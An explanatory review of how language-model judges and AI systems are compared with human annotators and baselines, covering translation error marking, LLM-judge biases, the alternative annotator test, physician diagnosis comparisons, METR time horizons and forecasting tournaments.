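Suppose *h* is 0.45 and *m* is 0.30. The mixed groups would average about 0.35, so the gap would appear to be 0.10 instead of 0.15. With only two rounds, as in the study's largest set of texts, no human pair remains, so this problem doesn't arise.

Even with this help, the models' scores for the 2023 texts agreed with human scores significantly less than human scores agreed with each other. The only exception was Gemini on Chinese to English, which matched the level of agreement between people.

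To compare the marks themselves, the researchers calculated F1, which is 1 if two annotators mark the same errors and 0 if none of their marks overlap. If one annotator marks four errors, another marks six, and three of the marks match, F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6), or 0.6. For the general measure, "span overlap", two marks match if they share at least one character. The other rows also require the same category or grade of error.

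| | Two people | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span overlap | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| No error in the passage | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

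Three of the models came close to people on major errors, but all four were far behind on minor ones. Although minor errors have a small weight, Almaghout and colleagues point out that they matter more as translations improve, because the best systems make few major errors and differ mainly in the minor ones.

GPT-OSS equalled people on mistranslations, and Gemini equalled them on grammar. Qwen agreed with people about which passages had no errors significantly better than people agreed with each other. But people hardly agreed about this at all, with an F1 of 0.10, so Qwen's 0.15 is still poor agreement.

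The models tested are no longer among the strongest. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared four models with professional annotators on 225 translated test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 0.55, while the others, including GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large, had between 0.13 and 0.23. So a better model can make a large difference. But only one person annotated each language, so we can't compare GPT-5.2's score with how well people agree with each other, or conclude that it has overtaken them. The study also used a stricter rule for when two marks match, so its figures aren't comparable with Apple's.

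### When people barely agree

Apple's other two comparisons covered many more languages. In one, annotators used MQM to mark errors in translations of web pages in 70 language pairs. The other used WMT's 2025 data, which annotators had marked with a simpler method called Error Span Annotation. They labelled errors as major or minor, without categories, and then gave each translation a score from 0 to 100 themselves. The table shows how often a model's scores agreed with people's significantly more, or significantly less, than people's scores agreed with each other.

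| | MQM: more | MQM: less | Error Span Annotation: more | Error Span Annotation: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 25 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS | 25 | 11 | 3 | 32 |
| Qwen | 10 | 18 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 55 | 3 | 28 |
| Total comparisons | 70 | 70 | 44 | 44 |

Gemini's MQM annotations agreed with people's better than people's agreed with each other in 25 language pairs. Twenty of these were among the 32 pairs without English, such as German to Japanese, where people agreed with each other least. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the models' success there to this low human agreement. For nearly all of the 70 pairs, human agreement was below an alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. They warn that when human annotators are this unreliable, a model that agrees with them better than they agree with each other may not be able to replace them.

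A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each person's score is the true quality of the translation plus an independent random error, and that two people's scores have a correlation of *r*. Each person's scores then have a correlation of √*r* with the true quality. If a model's scores have a correlation of *q* with the true quality, and its errors are unrelated to people's, its correlation with one person is *q*√*r*. The model matches human-human agreement when:

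*q*√*r* = *r*, so *q* = √*r*

| Correlation between two people (*r*) | Correlation with true quality that a model needs (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.09 | 0.30 |

In the last row, a model can match people even though its scores are only weakly related to translation quality. It is then as good as a single annotator, which is not good enough. Alpha also falls when annotators differ in severity, so these numbers can't be converted directly into Apple's, but the same reasoning applies. If the model shares a bias with the annotators, such as a preference for literal translations, it can match them with scores that are even less related to quality.

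Averaging scores from more annotators would give a better standard, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability of the human scores to 0.8 takes about four annotators if *r* is 0.49, and about 40 if *r* is 0.09. The alternative annotator test, the basis of Apple's method for replacing annotators, has the same weakness when annotators agree poorly.

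High agreement between people can be misleading too. For translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, people's scores had an alpha above 0.90, while the models' agreement with people was negative. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The guidelines told annotators to give zero for the wrong variety of a language, and people did. The models had the same instruction but gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. This exposed a serious failure in the models, but people's agreement came largely from this one rule, so it doesn't show that they would agree about the quality of ordinary translations.

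Other automatic scoring methods miss similar errors. When Kanojia and colleagues used standard metrics to pick the best of several translations into Kazakh, 54 of the 198 translations they chose were in another language, usually Russian. A person who knew Kazakh would have rejected these immediately.

Models might still help find problems in human annotation. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement between the two human rounds was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that something went wrong in one of the rounds. This is a good reason to check both, but it doesn't establish which is right, since the annotators in one round may simply have marked errors in a similar way to Gemini.

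Changing how people work may also make them more reliable. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which annotators were more consistent when they marked two translations of the same text side by side. WMT (2026) planned a contrastive human evaluation for this year's competition. Almaghout and colleagues also cite an experiment in which annotators who started from an AI system's marks found 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 without help, and were more consistent with each other. Some of that consistency may come from seeing the same suggestions, since two annotators who accept the same marks will agree even when they and the system have missed the same errors.

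## People and language models choosing the better answer

Choosing the better of two translations affects a ranking, but choosing the better of two chatbot answers may also change the chatbot. Developers commonly collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores higher. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the chatbot will learn to write longer ones, whether or not they are better.

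LLM judges now do much of the work of choosing between answers. They supply training signals, compare finished models and pick the best of several drafts. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that a judge's biases can spread through these uses into the models it is supposed to assess. A company that relies on people to catch such biases needs to know whether people have them too.

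### Changing one feature of an answer

Researchers probe a judge by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Some changes should make no difference, such as showing two answers in the opposite order or adding padding and bold headings. An inserted factual error should lower the score. An invented citation should never raise the score, so a higher score indicates bias. A lower score may be justified, because a judge who checks the citation has good reason to mark the answer down.

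*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of people and language models as judges. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), it found that judges could overlook misinformation and respond to signs of authority and attractive formatting. The models it tested are now old, so its lasting contribution is its design.

Tapwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLM judges penalised answers that expressed uncertainty, while people did not. Training a chatbot with such a judge would discourage it from expressing uncertainty, even if its users had no objection.

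The order of the answers strongly affects which one many models choose. *CARE* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping two answers reversed up to 30% of verdicts, and describes a preference for the second answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a strong preference for the first. The preferred position probably depends on the model and the task, so testing both orders is safer than correcting for a fixed preference.

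Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 650 questions in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Each question had six answers, and the models compared every pair in both orders. In the easier set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the harder set, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were more alike in quality. Twenty graduate students judged the answers to a sample of 50 questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which swapping the order changed the verdict.

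| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| People | 14.5 | 33.2 |

Each model judged both orders, but the two orders always went to different people so that nobody could rely on memory. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, while the model figure does not. Even so, on the harder set, ten of the 13 models contradicted themselves more often than two people contradicted each other. Some of the models' reversals are noise rather than a preference for a position, because the models ran with their usual randomness. Repeating the same order would show how many of the reversals are noise.

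Typos can also change a model's answer. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models read passages that answered loaded questions about two people, such as which of them lacked stamina. The models decided whether each passage pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos and slang and removed punctuation, at a level they considered realistic. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 12.3% of the passages, and GPT-5.4 did so for 2.1%.

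Most of these changes were from "neither" to naming a person. At realistic levels of noise, they were up to 120 times as common as the reverse. Because these errors don't cancel out, a model used to measure bias in messy social media posts would overestimate it. No people took this test.

### Is a lower score always a bias?

Xu and colleagues ran a much broader set of alterations in July 2026. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each, for seven kinds of change. Seven models scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 10. These are the average changes in score for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the original answers 5.84:

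| What the researchers changed | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Note about earlier reviewers' opinions | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Note about the author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations, either added or marked as missing | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length, slightly longer or shorter | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Note about whether anyone had revised the answer | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Name of a strong or weak model as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
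| Tone, scholarly or emotional | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The unfavourable versions usually had the larger effect. Even a note saying that nearly all earlier reviewers liked the answer lowered its score. Perhaps the model penalised any attempt to influence it, though the scores alone can't confirm this. The effects were smaller in some other models. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.36 on average for the unfavourable versions, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions.

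A lower score for an altered answer isn't necessarily a mistake. A shorter answer may have lost something important, and a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful is some evidence against it. Xu and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the altered answers with the originals on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equivalent. Six computer science graduate students rated 250 pairs that differed in length and 250 that differed in tone, with three ratings per pair. Three graduate students from the same pool then rated 250 pairs for each of four other changes: reviewers' opinions, social group, citations and revision.

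Average ratings of overall quality were between 2.94 and 2.99. An ordinary significance test found no difference from 3 for length or tone. The researchers also used an equivalence test, the stricter test that the 2018 translation claim lacked. They treated a difference of less than 0.30 as too small to matter, then tested whether the true average was between 2.70 and 3.30.

The ratings for length had an average of 2.94 and a standard deviation of 0.55. The standard error is 0.55/√250, or about 0.035, which gives:

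distance above the lower limit: (2.94 − 2.70) / 0.035 ≈ 6.9

distance below the upper limit: (3.30 − 2.94) / 0.035 ≈ 10.3

Both exceed the threshold of about 1.65 for significance at the 5% level, so the raters judged the two versions equivalent. The other changes also passed.

This is good evidence that rewriting the answers for length and tone didn't damage them. A judge that marked down the shorter versions was responding to their length rather than to a loss of content that people could see.

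The test is less conclusive about the attached notes because the human raters saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, while the models saw only one version. A person who read a single answer with a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful might also rate it lower. The ratings therefore support calling the models' reaction a bias, especially on questions the models could have checked themselves, but they don't show that people don't have the same bias. Testing that would require some people to score only the original and others to score only the altered version.

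The published averages also don't separate favourable notes from unfavourable ones. If the pairs included both, raters might have reacted to them in opposite directions and still averaged about 3.

The small pool of raters is another limit. The 250 pairs give a quite precise average for these students, but adding more pairs wouldn't show how other people would respond. Computer science graduate students may be unusually ready to ignore a note attached to an AI answer.

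### Can a model take a person's place?

Altered answers reveal particular biases, but a researcher who wants to replace human annotators needs to know whether a model's judgments are good enough overall. There is often no answer key. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed asking whether the model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. The test has five steps:

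1. At least three people label the same sample of about 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out.
3. The model's score, ρ(model), is how often its share is at least as high as the person's. The person's score, ρ(person), is how often theirs is at least as high as the model's. A draw counts for both.
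4. A statistical test checks whether ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost of using people.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them, after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose that three people and a model choose between answers A and B for five questions, and we leave out the first person.

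| Question | First person | Second person | Third person | Model | Closer to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | Draw |
| 2 | A | B | B | B | Model |
| 3 | B | B | A | A | Draw |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | Person |
| 5 | B | A | A | A | Model |

The model is at least as close as the person on four questions, so ρ(model) is 0.8. The person is at least as close on three, so ρ(person) is 0.6. Five questions prove very little, but suppose that the same proportions held for 100. For each question, we subtract the model's result (1 or 0) from the person's. These differences average −0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. With an ε of 0.2, the test statistic is:

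*t* = (average difference − ε) / (standard deviation / √*n*) = (−0.2 − 0.2) / (0.75 / √100) ≈ −5.3

A value below about −1.7 is significant before the correction, so the model wins against the first person. The researcher would next leave out the second person, then the third.

Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This allowance lets a model pass even if it represents the group slightly worse than a person does. That may be sensible when human labels are expensive, but passing doesn't show that the model is better than a person.

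They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts chose the better of two conversations with AI models. In 77% of comparisons, GPT-4o was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was, but many of these would have been draws, and it didn't win against any of the three experts. The dataset was also small, with about two experts per comparison, so the model usually had only one other person's opinion to match.

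The test depends heavily on the annotators. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators. They recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, using an ε below 0.1 and more items. They also prove that, for labels like these, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. If most of the annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a model has to do the same to get a perfect score.

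The original test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It replaces one of three human labels with the model's, much as Apple's translation study replaced a round of marking, and by default allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in 95 of 201 cases with the best prompt for each case.

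One dataset, of ordinary photographs, had an answer key. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, as they were for 94% of these photographs.

People agree much less about which answer is better. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 for one set of preferences between written answers, and between 0.01 and 0.12 for several sets of preferences between AI-generated pictures, videos or speech recordings. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also say the test can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

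### Human labels as the gold standard

Feng and colleagues think researchers should stop treating human labels as a gold standard. They point out that annotators often disagree, with agreement of only 66% and 63% in two well-known preference datasets. People also miss small mistakes in long answers, and may favour an answer because it fits their false beliefs.

An alternative test requires no labels. A good judge should give the same verdict when the answers swap places, and its preferences should form a consistent ranking. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. The test finds the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. At least that many verdicts must be wrong, because correct ones would be consistent. The test costs less than $7 with a cheap model, compared with an estimated $82,000 with people.

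Checking consistency helps find bad judges, but Ryu and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for reliability. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both checks perfectly.

Feng and colleagues needed outside data to show that their test measures more than consistency. They compared the 13 models' results with their error rates on two benchmarks that supply correct answers, one of them labelled by people. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.89, so among current models, inconsistent judges also tend to be less accurate. This might stop being true if developers trained judges to be consistent, because a judge can easily be consistent by always choosing the longer answer.

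Agreement between several models cannot replace an outside reference, as *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) acknowledges about its own LLM judges. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a panel of three strong models was hardly more consistent than its best member. On the harder set, 24.5% of the panel's verdicts depended on the order of the answers, compared with 25.0% of the best member's.

Human labels are much more dependable when the task is narrow. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave annotators the correct answer to each question and asked whether a model's answer matched it. The annotators agreed closely with each other, and their majority verdict was close to an LLM judge's. Researchers can therefore create a better reference by inserting a known error into an answer than by asking which of two answers people prefer.

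### What a human check can catch

As with pictures, how many of an LLM judge's mistakes a person can correct depends on their accuracy and their error consistency. If a person and a judge each choose the better answer 80% of the time, they could be making their mistakes on the same questions or on different ones, and the person can correct the judge only where their mistakes differ.

| Out of 100 comparisons | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
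|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the judge right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Same verdict | 68 | 84 |

In the second case, the person can correct half as many mistakes but agrees with the judge more often. A company that chose the judge that agreed most often with its reviewers would choose the second one, even though that judge is no more accurate and the reviewers would catch fewer of its errors. Higher agreement can also mean that a judge is more accurate, but finding out which explanation is correct requires some comparisons whose right answer is known.

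Recent experiments suggest which of a judge's errors people would catch. People should notice when a judge penalises an answer merely for expressing uncertainty, since they did not do this themselves in the experiments. They should also be able to correct self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. They are less likely to help with answers that are confidently wrong or confirm what the reader already believes, because *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* says that both people and models often prefer these. However, that paper gives no figures, and average preferences don't show how often a person and a model choose the same wrong answer. To measure that, researchers would have to give both the same pairs of answers, with a known error in one answer of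 each pair.

The choice of reviewers also matters. Omar and colleagues tested models on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Its annotators belonged to 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Reviewers from other groups might not notice where those three models went wrong.

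Reviewers who read the judge's verdict first can lose their independence, as happened with biased hiring recommendations. A written explanation may make this worse. Tapwal and colleagues showed LLM judges two summaries with labels stating which one a language model had written, and sometimes swapped the labels. The judges' explanations often changed to fit the labels, although the summaries stayed the same. The judges were much less sensitive to the labels when they had to record evidence from the text before scoring the summaries.

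Careful checking is also slow. The graduate students in Feng and colleagues' experiment needed 10.4 minutes per comparison on the harder set, so a company can check only a small share of a judge's verdicts and must choose which. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, calling it a tie or sending the comparison to a person.

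Xu and colleagues tried to predict bad verdicts from the activity inside Llama 3.1 8B. On three benchmarks they had not used for training, their detector had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling lowered scores from fair ones, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. The detector needs access to the judge's internal activity, which companies don't usually give their customers.

Swapping the order of the answers would never flag a judge that always prefers the longer answer, and a detector trained on known biases may miss unfamiliar ones. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of unflagged verdicts.

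## Human baselines in tests of AI capability

When a company announces that its AI outperforms doctors or programmers, it means that the AI scored higher than a particular group of them. Who was in that group and how they worked can change the result a great deal, even if the AI's score stays the same.

Wei and colleagues found the methods behind 115 human baselines inadequate and drew up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They based it on research about measurement in general as well as AI evaluation. A mistake in choosing the test items, recruiting people, running the test, analysing the scores or reporting the study can spoil the comparison.

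Sample size is an example from the analysis stage. Suppose that ten people average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points between them. The 95% confidence interval for the average of people like them is:

60 ± 2.26 × 15/√10 ≈ 60 ± 11

A model that scores 68% has not clearly beaten the average person. Testing 100 people would shrink the margin of error to about 3 points. Adding more questions wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the uncertainty comes from who happened to take part.

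Human and model results also need to be summarised in the same way. A model's average score and the best score from a group of people measure different things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks developers to justify any human score that is neither an average nor the same measure they used for the model.

Poor reporting can make it impossible to check any of this. Kang and colleagues audited benchmark reports and found that almost none stated the time limits and only one gave the resolution of people's screens.

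### Doctors with and without reference books

Microsoft's research on medical diagnosis shows unusually clearly how test conditions affect a human baseline, because the company reported physicians' results under more than one set of conditions. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

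In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced the first results of an AI system tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system solved 85% of them, while 21 physicians from the US and UK averaged 20%, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft AI tops human physicians in diagnostic accuracy*. But the physicians worked alone and without their usual resources, as Medical Economics pointed out.

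For a study that appeared in *Science* in October 2026, some physicians could use textbooks and web search. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Better Than Doctors*, gives the new figures, which also cover data from US emergency departments. These are the percentages of correct diagnoses:

| Cases | Physicians' resources | Physicians | AI | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | No references | 20 | 85 | 65 |
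| Journal cases, 2026 | No references | 22 | 83 | 61 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Textbooks and web search | 36 | 83 | 47 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | Not stated | 47 | 80 | 33 |

Two news outlets therefore described the same study differently. Park's article said the AI was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, which is the ratio for physicians without references. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, called it more than twice as accurate, which is the ratio for physicians with references.

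The physicians with references still worked alone, and they were generalists. Specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and the study tested neither, as Sizov (2026) notes in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*. Sizov also reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, though the panel arrangement added to it. A single model might therefore have done well too, so comparing a panel of AI agents with one doctor may be less unfair than it seems.

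The AI led under every condition, which is good evidence that it beats a generalist working alone on simulated cases. A hospital can't tell from these results whether to prefer it to a specialist. No single specialist would be an expert on all 304 cases, so a fair test would send each case to a doctor in the relevant field. The journal cases also exaggerate how often doctors are wrong in ordinary practice, because journals tend to publish unusual cases. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should reveal more about practice than either set of simulated cases.

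### Completion times as a scale

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard software tasks are by timing skilled people on them. It then finds the task length at which an AI fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

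To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the horizon, *p* is 0.5, which makes the left-hand side zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β). With *t* in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed on about 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

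The scale depends entirely on how long the people took. If they had all taken twice as long, log₂ *t* would be 1 higher for every task and the model's horizon would double, even though the model had solved the same tasks.

METR's contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended a top-100 global university. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asked them to work as quickly as possible. But they didn't know the projects beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in their normal job.

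*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the contractors could also use language models on one group of research tasks. This help makes people faster, which shortens the measured length of a task and lowers the models' time horizons. As assistants improve, the same task will seem to get easier unless METR keeps using the original completion times.

Typically, about four people attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the completion times for successful attempts only. Suppose two people finish in 2 and 8 hours, and two others give up after 10. The geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, although half the people had not finished after 10 hours.

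ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others by as much as individuals typically differ. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same number multiplies every model's horizon by that number and leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

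This reasoning fails if the error depends on the length of the task. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the others, and the trend would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

Equal steps on the scale may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while longer tasks became steadily harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

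### When tasks outgrow the people

The longer a task is, the harder it is to find people who will complete it. METR had no reliable human time for 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks. The share is higher among the longer tasks. Apart from 66 tasks that take less than a minute each, the set consists of two main collections with 162 tasks in total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only 96 of these with measured times, so 41% rely on estimates.

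These gaps matter more as models improve. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task set contained few very long tasks, and that the times people would need for them were more often guesses. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

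METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models are clearly improving, but the exact number of hours depends on how accurately METR can estimate the length of tasks that few people have completed.

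The 50% threshold also becomes harder to interpret on long tasks, because people often fail at them. If only half of the skilled people who attempt a 20-hour task succeed, a model that succeeds half the time has matched them, whereas on a 10-minute task it would be far behind. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with people's actual success rates, and finds that progress then looks faster. METR has given those rates little weight because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. That concern is reasonable, since a contractor may give up for lack of a reward even when the task isn't too hard.

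Completion time is not a useful measure for some work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On such tasks, the human baseline depends on the scorers' judgment, so it has the same problems of agreement and bias as essay grading.

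Horizons on tidy tasks may also be poor predictors of performance on ordinary work. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from other benchmark scores, so the ratios are rough.

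### Professional forecasters and bots

METR can check whether a program works, but one outcome can't prove a forecaster right or wrong for giving an event a 70% chance. A high average score may only mean that the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that forecasting scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with those of other forecasters, including people whose ability we already understand.

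Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments for bots and has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes these "Pros" as hand-picked. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the top bots against the team of Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better.

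| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots fell further behind the people in the first half of 2025, but the bots probably didn't get worse. The questions changed each season, and a relative score also falls when the people improve.

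The last result looks like a tie, but it is less precise than it seems. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the difference of 0.26 points. On a bell curve, that places the difference about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly:

0.26 ± 1.96 × 3.2, or from −6.0 to 6.5

Either the Pros or the bots might really be 6 points better. The result is good evidence that the 20-point gap is gone, but it doesn't establish that the two teams are equal. The early claim of human parity in translation had the same weakness.

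Wilson's choice to compare teams also matters. When he ranked the Pros and bots individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, much worse than the team of the top ten bots. Someone who can pick the best bots and combine them can expect forecasts about as good as the Pros', but a bot picked at random probably won't do as well.

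### Which people, and on what terms

Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. In October 2025, language models beat the median member of the public on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasts of real events, but they still trailed superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

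Even within one tournament, a bot's result can look better or worse depending on which people it is compared with. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, one bot came 37th of 551 entrants, ahead of about 93% of them. Among entrants who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, it came 37th of 51. All 36 entrants who beat it were therefore in this more active group, while many of those it beat had hardly competed.

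An average person is the right baseline when the AI would do something an ordinary person now does unaided. A company that already employs experts needs to compare the AI with those experts. A claim that AI is "superhuman" requires comparison with the best people available, and probably with a team, since people rarely tackle their hardest problems alone.

The human and AI sides should also be similar in number. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench is the median of a group, which cancels some of their individual errors. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing this median with a single model's forecast was unfair.

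By July 2026 the result had changed again, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models and superforecasters were probably level. Bots were also doing well against the public. In late August they held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

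Another condition to check is whether people and AI systems had the same information. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* calculates that a program copying this price would have outscored 442 of the 527 forecasters who saw it, and that none of them demonstrably beat it. If people and AI systems score equally well on such questions, it may be partly because both relied on the same market.

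Giving people and AI systems equal time can favour either side, as the experiments with brief glimpses of pictures showed. A short time limit is appropriate if the job allows only a glance. Otherwise, the test mostly measures how fast people are, which limits their performance rather than their competence.

Giving people equal tools means letting them use whatever they normally would, such as reference books for a doctor. If that includes an AI assistant, the result may be a better guide to whether a company should let the AI work unsupervised.

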